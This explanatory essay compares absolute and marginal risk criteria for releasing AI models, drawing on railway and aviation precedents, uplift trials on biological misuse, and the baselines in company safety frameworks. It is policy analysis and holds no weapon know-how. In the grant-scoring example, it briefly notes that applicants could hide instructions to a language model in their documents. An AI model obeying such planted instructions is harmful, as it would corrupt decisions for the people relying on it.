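# Absolute and Marginal Criteria for Accepting Risk from AI

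## Two ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable

An AI system meets an absolute criterion only if a stated total risk stays below a limit. It meets a marginal criterion if it adds no more than a stated amount to existing risk. AI developers, regulators and standards bodies use both kinds of criteria to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and the same system can meet one but fail the other.

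Suppose a company has trained a model that can talk a novice through part of the work of making a dangerous pathogen, and several publicly available models already give about the same help. The company and a regulator can both have the facts right and still disagree about whether the model may be released. The company applies a marginal criterion and concludes that it may, because release would change very little when people who want this help can already get it elsewhere. The regulator applies an absolute criterion, which considers how likely an attack is with all these models in circulation. That likelihood is already higher than the regulator will tolerate, so by this criterion the company must hold the model back.

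### What the terms mean

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) once used this as its general definition, but in 2009 broadened it to "effect of uncertainty on objectives", under which a chance of large profit also counts as a risk. Spouge and Skjong (2015) describe this change and keep the older meaning in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a survey of safety rules across industries for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) do the same for AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, because they want to prevent harm to people.

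A limit on probability must also specify a period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that aviation sets its limits per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they consider a period of twelve months. This period suits a company's yearly planning, but it would not cover a group that needs several years to develop a biological weapon.

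The strictness of a limit also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to have three limits of 30 in a million, one each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later merged them into a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about as strict as the old three together, even though the number is higher.

To keep the formulas simple, let $R$ be one number, such as the expected deaths in a year or the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. (Regulators often set several limits for accidents of different sizes, because one number may not distinguish a thousand small accidents from one disaster.) Let $s$ be the system being judged and $B$ the baseline, the state of the world against which the effect of adding $s$ is measured. Assessors disagree about which other AI systems, if any, belong in $B$,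 but for now let it be the world just before $s$ is released.

The standalone risk $R(s)$ is the risk the system would pose if no other source of the same harm existed. The ecosystem risk is the total risk of that harm from all sources together: $R(B)$ before the release and $R(B+s)$ after it. The added risk, which most of the literature calls marginal risk, is the difference between those two:

$$\Delta = R(B+s) - R(B)$$

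Added risk and standalone risk usually differ. If the new model mostly gives people help they could already get, $\Delta$ is much smaller than $R(s)$. But $\Delta$ can also be larger. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on AI companies' safety policies, that two models with slightly different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

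With these quantities, the marginal criterion is

$$R(B+s) - R(B) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest addition that the rule allows. The absolute criterion has two versions, each with its own limit $L$:

$$R(s) \le L_{\text{standalone}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R(B+s) \le L_{\text{ecosystem}}$$

Subtracting $R(B)$ from both sides of the last inequality gives $\Delta \le L_{\text{ecosystem}} - R(B)$, which shows why the two criteria conflict in the pathogen example. A limit on ecosystem risk also limits the addition, but the permitted addition shrinks as the baseline rises. Once the baseline alone exceeds the limit, the right-hand side is negative and even a system that adds nothing fails. The marginal criterion, by contrast, allows the same $\delta$ however high the baseline is.

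The disagreement disappears when a harm has no other source, because $R(B)$ is then zero and the standalone, ecosystem and added risks are equal. Koessler and colleagues give the example of an AI system escaping human control, which they count as a new risk, whereas cyberattacks were a problem long before AI. Even in that case, the three risks are equal only until another developer has a system capable of the same thing.

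AI companies seldom put values into these inequalities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance on harm-related tasks that trigger extra safeguards. Such a threshold can only roughly stand in for a risk limit, because a capability makes harm possible without showing how likely the harm is.

### Two meanings of "absolute"

The two versions of the absolute criterion are easy to confuse. Williams and colleagues define absolute risk as the total amount of risk, and much of their brief concerns the total across the ecosystem. But in a footnote to the definition they discuss the absolute risk "associated with a model", which is a property of one system. Both usages are common and neither is wrong, but they lead to different rules.

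European transport has used both rules at the same time, as Spouge and Skjong describe. The European Railway Safety Directive of 2004 asks member states to maintain railway safety and improve it where practicable, and regulators measure this with accident rates. If traffic doubles and the rate stays the same, the railway still complies, although about twice as many people die. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adopted a stricter aim in 2003, which is that the number of accidents caused by air traffic management must not increase, however many flights there are. If flights double, the risk per flight has to halve. Collisions are harder to hold constant because they tend to grow with the square of the traffic. Twice the flights under unchanged procedures would mean roughly four times the collisions, so controllers would have to prevent three out of every four to keep the number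 from rising.

A limit on the standalone risk of each AI model resembles the railway rule, because every model can comply while the number of models and the total risk keep growing. A limit on ecosystem risk resembles Eurocontrol's limit, and it makes each developer's permission depend on what everyone else has released. A weak model passes a standalone limit but fails an ecosystem limit if the risk from other sources is already too high. A dangerous model can fail a standalone limit but pass an ecosystem limit if there are few other sources of the harm and the regulator has set the standalone limit low enough.

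### Why added risk should be an amount

Koessler and colleagues use "absolute" in yet another sense when they advise stating added risk as an amount rather than as a percentage of the baseline. Their reason is that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Heart attacks kill millions of people a year and sharks kill only a handful, so the first rise is an enormous number of deaths and the second is less than one.

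A rule that allows every system to raise risk by 5% would be lax about common harms and far too strict about rare ones. The permitted amount would also grow with the baseline, so each release that raised total risk would let the next developer add slightly more. If a harm is new, its baseline is zero and a percentage increase is meaningless. Limiting the increase to a fixed amount, such as an additional one-in-a-million yearly probability of a given kind of attack, avoids these problems. However, it requires knowing roughly how large the baseline is, which is harder than it sounds.

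### Two railway rules that came before AI

Regulators were using rules of both kinds well before anyone proposed them for language models. One example is the French principle GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). According to *Risk acceptance criteria*, Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides for a risk assessment textbook, GAMAB requires a new guided transport system to offer a level of risk at least as good overall as that of any equivalent existing system. "Globally" means that the designer may trade one hazard against another. For example, a new metro could have somewhat more door accidents than an old one if it had sufficiently fewer collisions.

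The rule doesn't specify a numerical limit, so an engineer derives one from an existing system. According to Spouge and Skjong, the weakness is that the rule is meant to produce steady improvement but can't guarantee it, because the result depends on which systems the engineer picks for comparison.

Williams and colleagues and Ziosi and colleagues both cite GAMAB as a precedent for using marginal risk in AI. The parallel is close when a new system replaces an old one, because "at least as good" then means that the change adds no risk, which is the marginal criterion with $\delta$ set to zero. The parallel is looser when the new system runs alongside the old one. A second metro line as safe as the first satisfies GAMAB, but it adds its own accidents to the city's total. New AI models often join older ones instead of replacing them, so the parallel is looser for much of AI.

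Germany has used a rule with a fixed number, minimum endogenous mortality. Haugen and Rausand set out the derivation. "Endogenous mortality" is the yearly risk of death from what the rule calls technological facts, a broad group that includes work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself and sport. In developed countries this risk is lowest for children aged 5 to 15, and the rule takes their level as its reference:

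$$R_m = 2 \times 10^{-4} \text{ deaths per person per year}$$

A new transport system must not raise this significantly, and the rule puts a figure on "significantly":

$$\Delta R_m \le 10^{-5} \text{ deaths per person per year}$$

Among a million children of that age, the reference level corresponds to 200 deaths a year, and the new system may add at most 10.

This criterion works as a fixed ceiling on standalone risk, although it is worded as a limit on an increase, like a marginal criterion. Train accidents don't replace deaths from sport or machinery, so the increase is the system's own risk to the people exposed to it, which must stay under $10^{-5}$. The ceiling is one-twentieth of $R_m$, but both figures are constants, so it doesn't change when new systems arrive or when real mortality changes. It also doesn't limit the total risk. If the same child used twenty new systems, each exactly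 at the ceiling, that child's risk would double even though every system complied.

Both principles are still in use. The trade journal Global Railway Review describes minimum endogenous mortality as part of a method that the Swiss Federal Office of Transport recommends for railway projects. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, lists both principles as grounds for accepting a risk, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which applies the standard to automated driving.

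European mainline railways also allow both ways of approving a safety function. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) considers a system that detects obstacles and sounds the horn or brakes without a driver. The developer can either compare it with a reference system, such as the performance of human drivers, or show that the probability of an accident with one death is below $10^{-7}$ and of one with several deaths below $10^{-9}$. Both methods require data on how well the system predicts and detects collisions. Showing that the system meets the fixed limits also requires data on timetables, braking properties, the geometry of the route, how often obstacles appear on the line, and what a collision would do to the people on board.

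### The case for each criterion

People who favour absolute limits start from the person who gets hurt. Someone who dies in an epidemic is no better off if ten AI models each contributed only a tenth of the help that made it possible. People live with the total risk, so on this view the total should be limited. Haugen and Rausand call the ethical principle behind this equality: no member of society should bear a risk above a given level. They contrast it with the principle that state-of-the-art technology is acceptable, which assumes that a risk people have implicitly accepted in the past should remain acceptable. GAMAB relies on that assumption, and so does any marginal criterion that takes the present as its baseline. The assumption is weak if the present level of risk came about by accident or nobody ever agreed to it. Ziosi and colleagues also worry that total risk could climb unnoticed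 while each developer checks only its own addition.

Those who favour the marginal criterion argue that a company choosing whether to release a model controls only the difference between the world with the model and the world without it. If the model adds no risk, refusing to release it leaves total risk unchanged and deprives the public of its benefits. Koessler and colleagues apply a similar idea from law, the "but-for" test, to AI by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They conclude that where AI worsens an existing risk, a limit should usually apply to the increase. This argument is strong for a single release but weaker as a policy for a whole industry, because a regulator who sets a rule for every developer controls the differences made by many models.

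The other argument for the marginal criterion is that added risk is easier to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little data for estimating their probability. Williams and colleagues argue that a comparison can still be informative when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. The railway case supports this, since the comparison needs fewer inputs than the fixed limits do.

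But this advantage is smaller if the added risk has to be expressed as a number. An experiment may show that a model makes novices noticeably more likely to complete a dangerous task. Converting that result into additional expected deaths per year requires estimating how many people are attempting the task and how much damage a success would do. Largely the same unknowns make total risk hard to estimate.

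## How added risk is measured

When people could use a model to do harm, developers estimate the added risk with an uplift test. Uplift is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. Developers use a finding of "no significant uplift" to argue that a release adds too little risk to matter. A complete test has five steps:

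1. Name the threat: who might do what harm, and with what resources.
2. Choose the comparison group's tools, meaning whatever these people would use if they didn't have the model.
3. Measure how well people do the task with the model and without it.
4. Convert the difference into a change in expected harm, which is the $\Delta$ of the marginal criterion.
5. Compare $\Delta$ with the significance threshold $\delta$, the size below which an addition is too small to matter.

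These steps come largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which adapted them from threat modelling in computer security. The paper's framework is meant to assess how much risk openly published models add to the risk from existing technology and closed models. Analysts first describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, and only then give evidence of added risk. They then consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Defences matter because a model that writes convincing phishing emails does less damage if spam filters catch such emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

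The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete. Four of the seven, on spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, had no evidence of added risk. In an article for Stanford HAI, a university research institute, the researchers call an MIT study a cautionary tale because it didn't compare open models with closed ones or with a web search. A model may well give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the internet does too. They conclude that the earlier studies couldn't show on their own that open models had raised the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

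The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk when used to find software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made these much easier to produce than Photoshop had and the available defences were weak.

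### What recent trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no protocol and no training in the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

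Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The models seem to have helped with the earlier stages, since the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

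Trials on paper or on a computer tend to show more uplift than laboratory trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in uplift probably comes more from the tasks. A model can supply the answer to a written question, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure by hand and notice when something goes wrong. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

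Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes two trials with more expert participants. In one, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet group, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

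In the other trial, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic would have counted the result as notable if even one plan had been both substantially improved by the model and credible enough to carry out. The expert graders found no such plan and judged the results similar to those with earlier models. Because all ten participants had the model, the trial could show whether people using it reached a dangerous level of performance, but not how much the model contributed.

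### "Not significant" and "too small to matter"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but it may still be too small to matter. The Mythos Preview protocol trial found a significant improvement, which Anthropic didn't treat as notable because the assisted group missed the company's benchmark of averaging fewer than 1.8 critical failures. That benchmark doesn't take the control group's score into account. A trial can also find no significant difference even though the model makes an important one. This is more worrying for safety and can easily happen when the trial is small.

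Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and that a model raises this to 10%. The model has doubled the number of people who succeed. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that is, which they call 80% power. With a two-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is

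$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1 = 0.05$, $p_2 = 0.10$ and $\bar p = 0.075$ is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each group needs about 435 people.

Hong and colleagues had about 77 participants in each group. That would have been enough to detect the effect they had planned for, a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

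The confidence interval is more informative here than the lack of statistical significance. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. To conclude that uplift is too small to matter, the whole interval has to lie below the smallest increase of concern. This trial would reassure a regulator who cared only about a tripling of the success rate, but would leave the question open for one who cared about a 50% increase. It does count against the more alarming expectations, since experts and forecasters surveyed beforehand had predicted that 27% of the model group would finish.

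With ten people per group, a trial of this kind can detect only very large effects. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least five of the ten people with the model must succeed for the difference to be significant on the usual two-sided exact test. If the model gives each person a 10% chance of success, five or more will succeed in only about one in 600 trials.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies partly on a trial of this size. The company gave ten novices its own open model, Beam, and ten others a competing open model, Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference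 isn't statistically significant, but concludes from the trial that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because if one person in ten scores above zero, the true proportion could be anything up to about 45%, and there was no group without AI to compare either model with. The company also used benchmark scores and refusal tests when it judged Beam's added risk "immaterial".

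Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar result. In 2024 the company ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift. Anthropic said the pilot gave no strong evidence either way, and the company helped pay for a larger study.

A rule that requires only the absence of a significant difference therefore rewards developers for running small trials, because trials with fewer people are less likely to find one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to correct this by requiring researchers to name the smallest effect that would worry them and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. The reasoning is that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. In the example above, 95% power would require about 720 people per group instead of 435.

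In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They decided in advance to count uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. It had to meet both thresholds among people who wrote a plan with the model from the start and among people who used the model to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards for that domain, and a repeat test no longer found material uplift.

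Requiring both conditions is a sensible way to establish that a model helps, but a poor way to establish that it doesn't. Each domain had only about 45 people per group, so a real effect could easily have failed the significance test. Gupta and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when researchers compare many scores at once. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that this correction can hide real risks and recommends publishing the uncorrected results as well. The negative findings for the other three domains are best read as a failure to show a material effect, which is weaker than showing that the effect is small.

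### When the control group uses AI too

An internet-only control group has become harder to arrange because search engines now put AI summaries above their links and many everyday programs include an AI assistant. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the summaries, and recorded every use of the models on the study's own platform. They couldn't rule out that participants used AI elsewhere, though most of those doing the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage and had little reason to cheat. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

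Such contamination makes uplift look smaller than it is. If half of the control group in the earlier example secretly uses the model, the group's success rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. The measured uplift then falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5, although the model is just as helpful. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 2,000 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring AI use during a trial. It also recommends randomising whole clusters of people instead of individuals, which makes it harder for participants with access to share it with those without.

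Blocking the control group's access to AI more strictly solves the statistical problem but makes the group less realistic, because few people still use an internet without AI. The study then measures uplift relative to an earlier period. Anthropic does this deliberately, using the tools available in 2023 as its baseline, while Reflection AI used another current model. These baselines could give very different results for the same system, so an uplift figure means little unless the report states which tools it was measured against.

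### From uplift to expected harm

Even a perfect trial measures only performance. According to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, estimating risk also requires knowing how attackers behave and how each step leads from the capability to the harm. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\Delta = \sum_g \left(N'_g\,p'_g - N_g\,p_g\right) D_g$$

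The sum runs over groups of potential attackers, such as lone novices, organised groups and states. For each group $g$, $N_g$ is the number of attempts per year, $p_g$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D_g$ is the average number of deaths per successful attempt. The primes mark the values after the model's release.

Suppose there is only one group, it makes one attempt every ten years, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. If the model raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, it adds $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 50$ expected deaths per year. With ten attempts a year, the same increase adds 5,000. A developer with a significance threshold of 100 expected deaths per year would release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second, even though the trial result is the same in both.

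The model may also change how many people try. If attempts double from one to two per decade because the task now looks feasible, the added risk in the first case rises from 50 deaths a year to 150. An uplift trial can't detect such an increase in attempts, since the researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt. Estimates of $N$ have to come from other sources, such as intelligence agencies or records of past plots, and both have little data on attacks that have hardly ever happened.

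The success rate in a trial is also not the same as $p$. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without getting caught, and the participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Anthropic lists practical laboratory skill, operational constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials among the reasons measured uplift is hard to translate into real-world risk. Gupta and colleagues come somewhat closer to $p$ by asking experts how likely each written plan was to succeed and comparing their answers with the record of past attempts. But the experts were judging plans that nobody carried out, and their estimates apply only once someone has decided to attack.

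Results for novices may not apply to other attackers either. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone novice mainly gains information and troubleshooting help but is still limited by practical skill, while an organised group can divide the work among people who already have the skills. A state programme may gain little relative to its current abilities, but a small improvement could still matter more in absolute terms because the programme has the specialists and laboratories to use it. A trial on novices provides at best one of the $p'_g$ values, and the others must be guessed.

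### Comparing an AI system with the process it replaces

Other AI systems take over work that people already do, such as scoring grant applications. Measuring the added risk by comparing how many mistakes the system and people make requires ground truth, a record of what the right decisions would have been, which often doesn't exist. A court that detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. A bad choice of supplier may not be discovered for years.

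Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to make the comparison without ground truth. They replace the count of mistakes with three kinds of evidence that a computer can collect automatically:

- **Predictability** is how stable a system's answers are when evaluators repeat a question or reword it.
- **Capability** covers benchmark scores, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers.
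- **Interaction dominance** comes from games between the two systems, for example one in which each tries to change the other's mind.

One system beats the other only if it is at least as good on every dimension the evaluators selected and better on at least one. Otherwise the evaluators mark the two as incomparable and say which further tests might resolve the comparison.

The researchers tried part of the method on an organisation where two people scored each application and a third stepped in if the scores were too far apart. The proposal was to replace one of the two scorers with a language model. The model's scores were stable when the researchers repeated the task, though slightly more sensitive to rewording than the human scores. They agreed with human scores less often than human scores agreed with each other, and using the model changed how often the third reviewer stepped in. The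 scores also shifted in a way that might favour large vendors. The AI process was faster, but it created a new risk that applicants would hide instructions to the model in their documents.

These findings are useful before changing a process, and obtaining them didn't require anyone to establish which applications deserved to win. But the method can't show whether either process is safe enough because, like the railway rule GAMAB, it assumes the existing risk is tolerable. Chen and colleagues also assume that the AI brings no new kind of risk large enough to overwhelm the existing safeguards, though a risk assessment should include checking whether that is true.

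The substitute measures are also weak because reviewers can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong. A reviewer who always marks down small firms is consistent. If the human reviewers have this bias, a model that shares it will agree with them more often than a fair model would, and will look like the safer replacement.

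## What the added risk is measured against

Uplift depends on the control group's tools as well as the model. Suppose 12% of novices can complete a dangerous task with a new model. The table gives made-up success rates for the same novices with five other sets of tools, and the uplift a trial would find in each case.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Uplift (percentage points) | Question this comparison answers |
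|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the internet | 5% | 7 | How much does the model help someone who has no AI? |
| Best models of 2023 | 6% | 6 | How much more help is this than AI gave at a set date? |
| Developer's previous model | 9% | 3 | Does the upgrade make a difference? |
| Best open-weight model | 10% | 2 | How much help goes beyond what nobody can now withdraw? |
| Best competitor's model | 12% | 0 | Would holding the model back change anything? |

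A developer that treats anything below 5 points as immaterial would act on the first two results and ignore the other three. All five results are correct, so whether the developer acts depends only on the choice of baseline.

### What each baseline leaves out

Measuring a model's added risk against a baseline of no AI ignores the other models people could use. If ten companies had equally capable models, each model would show an uplift of 7 points, even though novices with access to all ten might do no better than novices with one.

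A fixed date makes results comparable from year to year. But threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, points out in its 2025 report on risk thresholds. If laboratory supplies become cheaper, more novices will succeed in 2026 than in 2023, even with identical software. Researchers who compare today's novices with a success rate recorded in 2023 would wrongly attribute that improvement to the model. They could instead give a control group today the tools of 2023, but those are hard to recreate because companies retire old models and the web has changed.

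The developer's own previous model is the most convenient baseline, because the company can run the same tests on both models. But the comparison doesn't show whether the previous model was safe. A company that compares each model only with the one before may never examine the whole rise from 5% to 12%.

Comparing a model with competitors' models comes closest to measuring what one release changes, but a company often knows too little about a rival's model to do this well. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier systems or only competitors' systems, and whether it should include systems competitors are expected to release. They warn that counting expected systems could lead every company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

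Open-weight models are the firmest part of any baseline that includes AI, because anyone can test them and nobody can recall the copies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies use open models as a baseline for security measures, according to Williams and colleagues, though it is less clear whether they may do so for safety measures. Allowing it for security makes sense, because guarding a model against theft achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. But this baseline ignores the effort of using an open model. Running a large one takes hardware and some skill, and Williams and colleagues note that switching to one from a closed model can be costly. A novice who would have a 10% chance of success with the open model may never get it working, so an easy-to-use app with the same capabilities could still add risk.

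A human performance baseline compares the model with a person, whereas the other baselines compare a person with the model to a person without it. This is useful when an AI system will replace human workers, or when people worry that a model could stand in for a scarce expert. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that researchers must measure human performance more carefully and report how they did it. Even a careful comparison leaves out scale, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model that matches one expert. The human process may also be a poor standard. Chen and colleagues, who compare AI systems with the processes they replace, mention that people consider some long-standing systems safe only by convention.

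### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) divides these baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The first two rows of the table are pre-AI baselines, and the last two are post-AI. The previous model is also a post-AI baseline if it was among the most capable available.

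A review of developers' safety frameworks found that companies did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. A statement that a model provides "no material uplift" could then mean that the model is hardly more useful than a search engine, or that it is very dangerous but no more so than its rivals. Those claims should lead to different decisions, and an outsider can't tell which one the company is making.

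Chen and Alaga are mainly concerned about a shift towards post-AI baselines. Each new model might then look safe because it adds little risk, while the risk from all models together becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The first recommendation takes almost no effort, but the third is much harder because no single developer controls the total risk.

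### What the companies' policies use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for models that could help a well-resourced team create new biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses it if the team could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" means, for example, "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Anthropic applies this baseline only to this threshold. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and the policy names no baseline for that help.

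Anthropic uses the post-AI baseline when deciding whether to go ahead despite high risk across the industry. It may then argue that its own systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. Readers of Anthropic's reports should therefore be able to learn about both absolute and marginal risk, which is roughly what Chen and Alaga wanted.

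Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that "without AI" and "in the past" can be different baselines too. One way to cross this threshold is for AI to contribute to doubling the pace of AI progress. Suppose the easy improvements have run out, so that human researchers alone would now work at half their old pace, and AI tools bring them back up to it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be today without AI, but no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 and explained that a case like this would not cross it, because progress might continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating. That is reasonable if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could be doing much of the research before the threshold is crossed.

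Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses different dates. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", according to the extract in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so Anthropic's hypothetical team has a capable chatbot that OpenAI's novices lack. For AI that speeds up AI research, the framework compares OpenAI's researchers with their own productivity in 2024. It also has a clause about competitors' models, so it uses at least three baselines for different purposes.

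OpenAI may change the 2021 date. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework* in August. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it classified its Astra model as having critical cybersecurity capability in *Path to Astra*. A new version could keep the date, make it later, or replace it with a post-AI baseline. A later date would make the same model's uplift look smaller.

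Other companies let the baseline move with the market. Williams and colleagues collected their wording in October 2025. Under Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, the company considers the uplift that a model provides "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". The word "currently" makes this a moving baseline, and the mention of open-weights models makes it clearly post-AI. Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, is vaguer. Its test is whether a model gives materially more help than public research or "existing tools, such as internet search". The only example is a search engine, but a rival's chatbot is also an existing tool, so Amazon could use this wording to justify either kind of baseline. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, formally allows the company to justify a deployment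 by comparing the added risk with that of competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Meta's "uniquely enabling" test

Meta's February 2025 framework reserves its highest risk level, "critical", for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta defines this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Frontier Model Forum says the comparison covers existing tools and resources, including other frontier models.

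Meta's test is more permissive than Microsoft's or Amazon's, although all three can include other companies' models in the baseline. An ordinary marginal criterion depends only on the size of the increase in risk. Read literally, Meta's definition counts a model as critical only if the scenario has almost no chance of happening without it. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack with existing tools, and a new model raises this to 50%. Under the ordinary criterion, the added risk is 49 percentage points. But the attack was already possible, so the model isn't strictly necessary and doesn't meet Meta's definition of "critical".

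The definition also fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either model makes a previously impossible attack possible. Neither model is uniquely enabling, because the attack could have happened with the other one, yet the two releases together created the whole risk. Meta could make the same argument about its own earlier models, since the definition refers to "this particular model" and not to Meta's models as a group.

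Meta may apply the test less literally than this. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company applies the definition, and its phrase "an essential controlling factor" leaves some room for judgement. Meta also has "high" and "moderate" levels, so a model below the critical level may still face restrictions, although Meta also weighs the benefits when it decides how to release such a model.

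### The baseline in California's law

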